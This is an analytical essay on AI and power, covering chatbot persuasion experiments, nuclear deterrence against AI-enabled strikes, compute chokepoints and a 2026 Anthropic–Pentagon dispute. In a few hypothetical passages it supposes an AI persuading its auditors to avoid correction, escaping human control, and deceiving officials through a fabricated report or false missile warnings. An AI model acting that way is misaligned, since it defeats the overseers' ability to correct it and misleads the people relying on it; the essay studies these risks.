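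The American result in Lin's study is small compared with the others. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift is still about four times the effect of ordinary advertisements in earlier elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shift reached double digits when the topic was a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The most likely explanation is that Americans had firm views on Trump and Harris and much weaker ones on psychedelics. If so, AI has the most influence where people's opinions are weak.

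AI did better than every group of human persuaders in the expert study. It beat the debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though they chose the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time preparing and could win £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of argument rather than special insight into the listener. The 2025 experiments on British issues support this, since giving the models personal information about each participant added less than half a point on average. However, Chen and colleagues found that instructions to argue with information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the method does not suit every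 model.

Arguing this way made the chatbots less accurate. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers had tested against professionals, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 British experiments as accurate. Telling a later version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on facts made it more persuasive but reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than before. Lin's chatbots were mostly accurate too, but Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

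Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. In the petition study, the versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Using information about the issue to argue for the cause was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. Getting supporters to act is an important kind of power, but it does not give them new desires.

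### From some points on a scale to rule

An AI that ruled by shaping preferences would have to sway most people, or at least the people who matter, on a wide range of questions, including whether to keep the AI running. The changes would have to last despite everyone pushing the other way. Bales notes that an AI could influence civilisation indirectly in this way. He thinks this raises issues similar to those of disenfranchisement, though he does not call it that.

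**Rival persuaders.** In most of these experiments, participants hear from only one side, whereas real voters hear from both. If two campaigns used equally persuasive models, their effects might largely cancel out. The technique would also be hard to monopolise. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. But the study of expert persuaders points out that a company that decides which positions its models will argue for can tilt a contest even if both sides use the same models.

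Rivals can also try to weaken an AI's influence by casting doubt on it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* states its finding in its title, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning helped in two studies with 3,208 people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3, while telling them only that it was an AI did nothing. In *Just the Facts*, however, announcing that the AI would try to persuade made no detectable difference. One of these last two papers covered policy issues and the other conspiracy theories, which may partly explain the different results. Rivals can also only give a specific warning if they know about the persuasion attempt.

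Participants in these studies were paid to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a campaign would spend about $48 to gain a vote through AI conversations and about $100 through advertisements. The AI estimate assumes that each conversation has a five-point effect and costs about five cents in computing. Computing therefore accounts for only about $1 of the $48 (0.05 ÷ 0.05), so presumably nearly all the money goes toward getting people to talk to the chatbot.

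That obstacle is shrinking. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns whose AI agents could hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. More importantly, people now go to chatbots on their own. About half of American adults use them, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The supplier of a popular assistant already has the attention that a campaign has to pay for.

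The effects of a single conversation with an AI fade over time. In the expert study, AI's effect had fallen to about a seventh of its original size after five to ten months. Its effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one conversation with an AI had no lasting effect on hostility between parties.

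Whether repetition would make up for this depends on how often people talk to the AI and whether later conversations work as well as the first. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by *s* points and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the shift just after each one settles at

*s* / (1 − *r*).

If a conversation each month shifts opinion by 10 points and 40% of the shift survives until the next one, the total approaches 10/0.6, or about 17 points, and falls back to about 7 before each new conversation. If the conversations are weekly and the shift decays at the same monthly rate, about 80% survives between them and the total approaches 49 points. This assumes that the fortieth conversation is as persuasive as the first. But people have probably heard the best arguments by then, and those who are still unconvinced may be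 the hardest to persuade.

Researchers have only begun to collect the data that could settle this. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italians through four waves of conversations with AI and, citing earlier work, suggests that repetition affects people in varying ways. The study of expert persuaders leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. A more capable AI might also be more persuasive than any model tested so far. Among the models of 2025, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points, but nobody can safely extend that trend to a superintelligence.

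These experiments also differ from the third face because participants who discuss immigration with a chatbot know that people disagree about it. Lukes was concerned with desires so settled that people never question them, and schools, churches and parties take years to instil such desires. A closer test would give several thousand consenting people assistants with different slants for a year, then measure their views on matters they had never asked the assistants about.

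The evidence so far gives good reason to think that AI could swing a close vote on an unfamiliar question, but little reason to think that it could keep a whole population content against its interests. AI persuasion of a smaller group may be the more serious worry. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems. An AI trying to avoid correction might need to convince only a few dozen of them, and it could easily reach them repeatedly because they already spend their working days reading what it writes. However, the auditors would be experts on their guard, and the experiments did not test such people.

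### Is anticipation a fourth face?

Tumin and Edelmann argue that the three faces of power all assume a world that human institutions create and that changes at roughly human speed. They propose a fourth face, pre-emptive power. Their examples include hospital teams that use predictions to choose which patients to treat first, trading algorithms that change positions in milliseconds, and feeds that promote some stories and bury others.

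Most of these cases fit older concepts of power. A feed that buries a story controls the agenda, and one that changes what its readers want exercises the third face of power, even if it relies on a forecast. A trading algorithm that buys before everyone else mainly has *power to*. It may leave others with worse prices, but it does not have to change their minds or keep anything off their agenda. A hospital that treats a patient early may simply be providing good care.

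A harder case is a landlord whose AI predicts that a building's tenants will organise against the next rent rise. The landlord quietly offers a discount to the three tenants most likely to lead the protest, and no protest takes place. Nobody has lost a vote, and the landlord has not changed anyone's beliefs about rents. The grievance may never form, in which case Bachrach and Baratz would have nothing to find. But the discount is an ordinary payment, and Dahl's formula still applies because a researcher can compare the probability of a protest with and without the discounts.

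Here the stronger party anticipates what the weaker ones will do and acts first, whereas in Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions the weaker party does the anticipating. Rulers with informers have long done the same, but an AI could do it for millions of people at once and carry out the response itself. This change seems too important to dismiss as a faster version of the old faces of power, but it is not a separate kind of power. A can use forecasts to decide when to act and on whom, but still has to pay, threaten, persuade or conceal. Forecasting also makes each of these harder to detect, because the people affected may never learn that there was anything to decide.

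## Hard power and soft power

An AI that can predict what people will do still has to influence them, by threatening, paying, persuading or deceiving them. The American political scientist Joseph Nye divided such methods into *hard power* (getting one's way by force, threat or payment) and *soft power* (getting one's way by attracting or persuading others). He introduced the term "soft power" in 1990, when nearly half of Americans believed their country was in decline. In the original article, reprinted in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (Nye, 2023), he, like Dahl, looks for power in changed behaviour rather than in resources.

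Hard and soft power lie on a spectrum. In a paper in the EDUCAUSE library, Nye describes it as running from coercion through payment and agenda-setting to pure attraction. Soft power therefore overlaps with the second and third faces of power. But soft power need not harm the people it influences, unlike the third face on Lukes's account. For example, a country that copies another's patent law because it admires the results may be right to do so.

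Nye's distinction between hard and soft power concerns how an actor tries to influence others, not which instrument it uses (The Diplomat, 2013). People often call armies hard power and films soft power, which confuses a resource with a way of using it. Armed forces can also attract support by protecting allies and helping friends, as Project Syndicate's *Is Military Power Becoming Obsolete?* notes. Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* criticizes common usage for still confusing the type of capability with the logic of its use, which the table separates.

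| Resource | A hard use | A soft use |
|---|---|---|
| An army | Threatening a neighbour with invasion | Rescuing the neighbour's people after an earthquake |
| A rich economy | Paying for votes at the United Nations, or cutting off trade | Offering a model of success that others want to copy |
| A broadcaster | Threatening to expose a minister's secrets | Making programmes that foreigners admire |
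| A leading AI model | Threatening to cut off a ministry that relies on it | Winning the trust of foreign users |

### Taking, deterring and compelling

Within hard power, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished *brute force* from *coercion* in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or destroys something whatever the victim decides, while coercion uses the threat of harm to get the victim to comply. A burglar who breaks open a safe uses brute force, and one who threatens the owner to get the combination uses coercion. The threat can work only if the owner is alive, believes it and expects to be safe after giving in.

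Coercion can use a threat to deter people from doing something, or to compel them to do something or stop. Compelling is usually harder because the state making the threat has to set a deadline and its target has to back down where others can see, whereas a state that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait.

The dominance doctrine relies on both brute force and coercion. A leader that wrecks a rival's data centres with a cyberattack uses brute force. If it threatens to destroy the rival's electricity grid unless the rival dismantles the data centres itself, it is trying to coerce. Ruling the world would require a great deal of coercion, and a rival can refuse the leader's demands if it can deter the leader from punishing it.

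### Why nuclear weapons are the main test

Nuclear weapons are the best-known way for a weak state to resist a strong one. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon follows Schelling in arguing that these weapons changed politics because they let a state devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

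Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons existed to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear states are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

This protection depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If AI let one state take that ability away from its rivals, it would remove the main obstacle to coercing them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, goes further and holds that a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This definition is easier to check than Bostrom's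 but less demanding, since a state could disarm every rival without dominating the world.

### What a disarming strike has to achieve

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker can destroy the other side's weapons, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down whatever it fires. The table combines their account of the first two with Pimpale's.

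| Target | What protects it | How AI might help the attacker | How the defender might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Only a near-direct hit destroys them, and they can launch fastest | More precise missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes | More silos, higher alert |
| Mobile launchers | They hide under bridges and in tunnels, and move at night or under cloud | Software that finds them in satellite images and shrinks the area to bomb | Decoys, netting over roads, faster driving, attacks on satellites |
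| Submarines | They are very quiet, the ocean is vast, and seawater blocks radar | Combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes; underwater drones that follow them | Jamming, recordings of submarine noise, patrols in protected waters |
| Command systems | Deep bunkers, airborne command posts, duplicate networks | Cyberattacks that delay or confuse orders | Cutting links to outside networks, standing orders to retaliate |

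The attacker has to do all this almost simultaneously, because any force it leaves until later may fire, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Destroying the enemy's leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

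China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would be an astonishing military success, but would leave 30. If China launched those 30 and missile defences stopped 90% of them, three would still get through.

Destroying every warhead is far harder than destroying most of them. If an attack has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, independently of the others, the expected number of survivors is only 0.6, but the chance of destroying all 600 is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.991% per warhead.

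In reality the chances are not independent, because many warheads share a submarine or a radio link, so averages are misleading. A plan with a 95% chance of destroying every warhead and a 5% chance of destroying none also destroys 95% of them on average, but if it failed, the attacker would face all 600.

Whether 30 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Winter-Levy says that most academic theorists think they are, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that took this view might accept a very imperfect strike if it thought the alternative was worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that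 states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear state

Aschenbrenner argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He argued that better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

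Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows what such a lead can do on a battlefield, not whether it can prevent nuclear retaliation. The essay also cites the defense of Israel, in which Israel and its allies stopped a reported 99% of 300 missiles from Iran, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have meant three nuclear explosions.

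*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more careful case. It argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a state that relies on missile defence loses the spending race. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork, and cut the leading state's military hardware costs by a factor of ten. If its interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

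Going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, however. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The argument works better if it includes the cost of the first strike. Suppose the strike destroys 95% of whatever the defender builds and uses one $1 million missile per target. To have one more missile survive, the defender must build 20, for $20 million. The attacker must then spend $30 million, $20 million on extra missiles and $10 million on an interceptor. If both of the attacker's costs fall tenfold, its total drops to $3 million, and the defender cannot keep up by building more of the same missiles.

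But the defender can build decoys instead of more real launchers. If a $50,000 fake launcher draws a $100,000 missile, the attacker loses more money than the defender. Much therefore depends on whether AI can distinguish real launchers from fakes.

Pimpale also expects the moral barrier to weaken. More precise missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. This might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, and leaders have started wars that killed that many people.

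### The case against

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defender will respond, often with simple means such as netting and decoys, which do not require advanced AI. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance, where missile defence could not stop them. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get huge volumes past the authorities despite great efforts to stop them. AI can also help the side that hides. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that could imitate nuclear submarines and fake images that might appear in an attacker's satellite feeds.

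Nobody could rehearse the strike either. It would involve thousands of steps against an enemy trying to mislead the attacker, and Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani imagines an official telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order the strike, the president would have to believe this and risk the destruction of American cities if it were wrong.

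These replies assume that the defender has time. Winter-Levy accepts that there may be dangerous periods if AI improves faster than states can adapt. The defender would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice that the rival's AI had become much better at analysing existing data. Adaptation can be very slow. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all.

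The sceptics seem to have the better case if the leader's advantage takes years to build, since cheap countermeasures can then keep pace. Their case is weaker if the advantage appears within months and the rival doesn't notice, although the attacker would still have to trust an untested plan. Some writers compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be confident either way about whether deterrence would hold.

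Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### What a deterrent that holds would still permit

A secure deterrent limits both the scope and the domain of the stronger side's power, but the stronger side can still use hard power in many disputes. A deterrent best protects a state's vital interests, such as its territory and the survival of its government. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic resources, Winter-Levy notes, and still have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. But a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe in a dispute over market share or a technical standard.

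Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a leader in AI could threaten or invade them unless an ally protected them. Fearon expects advanced AI to help states take territory from non-nuclear opponents, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and perhaps less important territory from nuclear ones. A state could therefore come to dominate most of the world's governments but not a handful of others. This would fall short of Bostrom's "complete world domination", but people in the dominated countries would still lose their independence.

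A state that had disarmed every rival would still have to get people to obey. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance over the Taliban but lost. It was also the only nuclear power for a few years and did not use that advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

Generous and colleagues warn that an AI that has escaped human control might be impossible to deter or threaten. Such an AI has no cities to threaten, although it might care about data centres or some goal that humans could frustrate. To deter it, humans would have to find out what it values, be able to damage that, and convince the AI that they would.

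### Do popular models bring their makers influence?

*Hard Decisions on Soft Power* (Nye and Wang, 2009) traces a country's soft power mainly to its culture, political values and foreign policies. A popular AI model might add to it in two ways. People who admire the model may think better of the country it comes from, and the model's answers may spread that country's views. Only the first depends on users knowing where the model comes from.

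*Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, separate hard power from soft power fairly clearly. Their makers cannot threaten to switch off copies running on other people's machines, so any influence those copies give them must come some other way. Modern War Institute reports that the Trump administration supports open-weight models largely so that the world will adopt American rather than Chinese AI. This shows that the American government expects to gain something from adoption, but it does not show that adoption brings influence.

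There is little direct evidence that Chinese AI models increase China's soft power. Download counts measure use, and a start-up may choose a Chinese model simply because it is free. Polls measure attraction to China more directly, but they cannot show that a model caused it. Users might also admire the engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek without thinking any better of the Chinese government. Similarly, Nye and Wang describe Americans as impressed by China's economic achievements but probably unable to say whether the country had made them because of the Communist Party or despite it.

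An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects. For several months, two groups would use a Chinese model and two would use an American one, and within each pair only one group would learn where its model came from. If admiration matters, people who know the origin of their model should come to like that country more. If the answers matter, users of the two models should come to disagree more on questions such as the status of Taiwan, even if they do not know the origin. The persuasion experiments make this second effect plausible, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to answer differently.

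Changed opinions would be only a resource until they led some government to act differently. Nye and Wang suggest, for example, that a rising country is less likely to frighten its neighbours into allying against it if it combines hard power with soft power. A leader in AI that gave its models away might therefore provoke less resistance than one that kept them to itself.

### Poor measures and hidden pressure

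Scholars disagree about what soft power is and how to measure it. Bakalov (2019) observes in *Whither Soft Power?* that growing interest in the term has brought little agreement. Rankings of soft power differ widely. An index published by the International Monetary Fund for 2021 placed the United States seventh in the world, and the magazine *Monocle* placed it first a year later. Nye and Wang answer that hard power has a similar problem, since Britain and France had more tanks than Germany in 1940 and France still fell. That is true, but tanks are easier to count than soft power is to measure.

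The political scientist Janice Bially Mattern argues that apparent attraction can also conceal pressure. When President George W. Bush told other countries that they were either with the United States or with the terrorists, governments that refused to side with the United States risked losing their standing as decent members of the international community, even though he did not threaten to invade them. She calls this pressure "representational force" and counts it as hard power.

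A government could put the same kind of pressure on its allies by announcing that free countries use American AI. Some allies might adopt it because they liked it, and others because they feared being labeled unfree. Researchers could not distinguish these motives by counting the countries that signed up, but they might be able to by interviewing officials or by comparing these allies with countries that heard no such announcement.

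### An adviser people trust

Nye and Wang hold that individuals can have soft power as well as countries, and their definition does not exclude AIs. Suppose a minister has come to trust an AI adviser and cancels a dam because the adviser recommends doing so. Nye and Wang define power as the ability to get the outcomes one *wants*, so the adviser has soft power of its own only if the aim behind the recommendation is its own. An investigator could test this in the same way as for the transport ministry's options paper.

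Soft power used for bad aims is still soft power. In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye wrote that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had a great deal of it among their followers, and that "it is not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms."

Deception is different because it interferes with people's ability to choose. *Soft power* (Nye, 2021) discusses coercion and voluntary choice using the idea of "sharp power". The term usually means the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes, and Nye has classed it as a type of hard power. If the adviser invents a safety report to stop the dam, the minister's agreement is not voluntary in the relevant sense, so the adviser's power is no longer soft. Leaving out a report that favours the dam is harder to classify, since every adviser leaves things out. A reasonable test is whether the minister would object on learning what the adviser had omitted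 and why.

Still, the invented report works only because the minister already trusts the adviser, so soft power can make deception possible. Advisers who deceive usually risk losing that trust, which gives them a reason to be honest. An AI that needed to deceive people only once, on a matter that decided all later ones, would not have that reason.

Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, and is unsure what anyone could do about it. The persuasion experiments don't come close to showing such an ability. But if those people already relied on an AI to interpret warnings of an attack, it could mislead them without brainwashing them, for example by telling them that no missiles were coming.

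## Structural power

People who rely on a single AI system to interpret warnings of an attack depend on whoever built it, even if the builder never tries to influence them, because the builder has already decided what the system looks for and how it reports a doubtful signal. *Structural power* lies in arrangements like this one, which others must act within, or in the ability to set such arrangements.

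The political economist Susan Strange gave the best-known account of it in *States and Markets* (1988). Many scholars then thought that the United States was in decline because its share of the world's material resources had shrunk. Strange replied that American decisions still shaped the conditions under which everyone else had to choose. An actor with structural power need not tell others what to do, because it can change which options they have and what each one costs. Strange identified four structures in which an actor can have such power:

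- *Security*: who protects whom, against what and on what terms
- *Production*: who decides what to make, how and for whom
- *Finance*: who can create credit and who can get it
- *Knowledge*: who finds and stores knowledge, and who may use it

Power in one structure often supports power in another. A country with large capital markets can finance data centres, which its companies can use to train leading models. Its armed forces can use those models to protect allies, who then have a reason to buy from the same companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies Strange's account to AI, with Spain and Chile as examples of countries outside the frontier. Such countries may adopt AI widely without controlling the money, hardware or technology behind it.

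### Three meanings and a warning

Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, found that scholars were using the term for three different things:

- *Indirect institutional power*: someone deliberately changes the rules within which others bargain, which includes controlling the agenda. A government might persuade an international body to adopt an AI safety standard that only its own companies can meet cheaply.
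- *Unintended power*: someone's choices greatly affect others without being aimed at them. Around 1980 the American central bank raised interest rates to bring down inflation at home. This made Latin American governments' dollar debts much more expensive, and in 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay. An AI company that retires an old model to free up computing could similarly break the software of thousands of firms abroad.
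- *Impersonal power*: an arrangement systematically favours some people although nobody designed it to. Models tend to work best in English because so much of the text they learn from is in English, and this helps people who speak it.

Strange's concept is mainly about unintended power. Guzzini illustrates it with the Chinese saying that it makes little difference to the grass whether the elephants above it are making love or war.

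One objection to the idea of impersonal power is that it commits the *benefit fallacy*, which is to treat people as powerful because they benefit from a system. English speakers benefit from the way models learn, but they do not control it, and we would not usually call someone powerful merely for being lucky. Guzzini accepts that benefiting from a system is not the same as controlling it, but he thinks it would be odd to describe power in a society without mentioning whom its arrangements regularly favour.

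Structural power covers deliberate rule-making, side effects and the spread of English, so the concept may be too broad to explain anything. Guzzini points out that "the United States won because of its structural power" leaves open the same question as "the United States won because of its resources", namely how the power or the resources led to the win. He therefore proposes a pair of concepts, one for the power of agents and one for the impersonal way in which a system governs them. An explanation that attributes the success of American AI companies to structural power should specify which arrangement helped them, whether anyone could have changed it, and what their rivals would have done under a different one.

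### Barnett and Duvall's four types

Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, sort the concepts more systematically. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape actors' capacity to control their own fate. They distinguish power that works through what existing actors do to each other from power that works through the relations that make them the kinds of actors they are. They also distinguish power that works directly from power that works at a distance.

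Some relations make actors what they are. To be a master, for example, is to stand in a particular relation to a slave, and the master's powers come with that position rather than being acquired later.

| | Directly | At a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Through what actors do to each other | *Compulsory power*: a cloud company threatens to cut off a customer that buys from a rival | *Institutional power*: a few states write licensing rules that determine, years later, which other countries can build large data centres |
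| Through relations that make actors what they are | *Structural power*: an AI company and the contractors who rate its models' answers hold positions that exist only in relation to each other, and the company's position includes deciding what a good answer is | *Productive power*: once officials start to speak of "frontier labs", a few companies gain the standing to advise governments on AI |

"Structural" has a narrower meaning in this table than in Strange's work. Barnett and Duvall discuss her account of American power under institutional power. They see the four types as compatible. For example, productive power can make compulsory power seem legitimate when a government creates the category of "untrusted supplier" and then excludes the companies it has placed in it.

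### Advanced chips and cloud computing

The supply of compute is the clearest case of structural power in AI. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. They add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

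These shares measure different things, and none of them measures power directly. A company that sold 83% of the world's garden chairs would have little power, because customers could easily buy from someone else or do without. Nvidia's customers could not switch so easily, because its rivals have limited capacity and much of the software that AI developers use was written for Nvidia's chips. Many of those rivals also depend on TSMC, so the remaining 17% of the market is not an independent source of supply. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

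The hubs in this chain lie in different countries. The United States has legal authority over Nvidia and the three cloud companies, but not over ASML's or TSMC's factories. It influences those factories partly by applying its export rules to foreign goods made with American technology and partly by putting pressure on allies. The claim that "the United States controls compute" therefore combines power it has over its own companies with power that depends on the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan.

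### Surveillance and denial

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states use network hubs in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the places that already have the most connections, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. If a state has legal authority over a hub and officials able to use that authority, it can watch what passes through or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call the first the *panopticon effect* and the second the *chokepoint effect*.

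Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Hubs in the AI supply chain differ in how well they support each mechanism.

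| What the supplier provides | What it can watch | What it can deny |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who orders them, but little after delivery | Future deliveries |
| Cloud computing | Who rents computing, how much and when | All access, immediately |
| A model on the developer's own servers | Requests and answers, within the limits of its privacy promises | All access, immediately |
| A model inside the customer's own systems | Perhaps nothing | New versions and support |

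American export controls on AI chips work mainly by denial. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times since. It also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023. But the US government could not easily track chips sold elsewhere, because chips do not transmit their location. Renting out computing instead of selling chips would give the supplier much more ongoing power, because it could see how much each customer used and cut off access at any time.

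### How a target gets around a hub

Smugglers take advantage of weak surveillance. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range is evidence that no one can observe much of this trade.

The target can also find substitutes. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that complied with the 2022 rules, until the United States tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies such as Huawei have built their own chips. Every use of a chokepoint gives the target and any other country that fears similar treatment a reason to pay for alternatives. A state that cuts others off may therefore weaken the hub its power depends on.

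Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would have bought a million advanced chips in a year without controls. Controls end all legal sales, but smugglers bring in 150,000 chips and local factories make the equivalent of another 250,000. The country ends up with 60% less computing than it would have had. That could matter a great deal in a close race, but it is far from a complete cut-off.

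*Distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may reduce the loss in capability further. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the trial and error, so the copier needs less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. One of them performed better at reasoning than a model of the same size that had learned through extensive practice instead.

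DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a company can do the same with a rival's model if it can collect enough answers. The rival has some power of surveillance and denial, since it can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but it cannot stop everyone without also turning away paying customers. The copier still needs chips to run the model for its users. It also needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

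Export controls can slow a rival down, and a delay might be decisive if AI capabilities jump at some threshold. If there is no such jump, the leader has to keep finding new ways to block the rival as it works around existing controls.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the government calls the Department of War) tested whether an AI supplier can hold structural power over a state. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

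On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

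Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law, which dates from 2018. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

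On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

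Hegseth complained in the February meeting that Anthropic wanted a veto, and said that many other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. But Anthropic's position was weak by Farrell and Newman's standards. The California court found it undisputed that the company had no back door into the Pentagon's systems, could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not technically enforce its restrictions. Anthropic had a contract and could withhold future work. If other vendors could easily replace it, as Hegseth suggested, its refusal hardly changed what the Pentagon could do.

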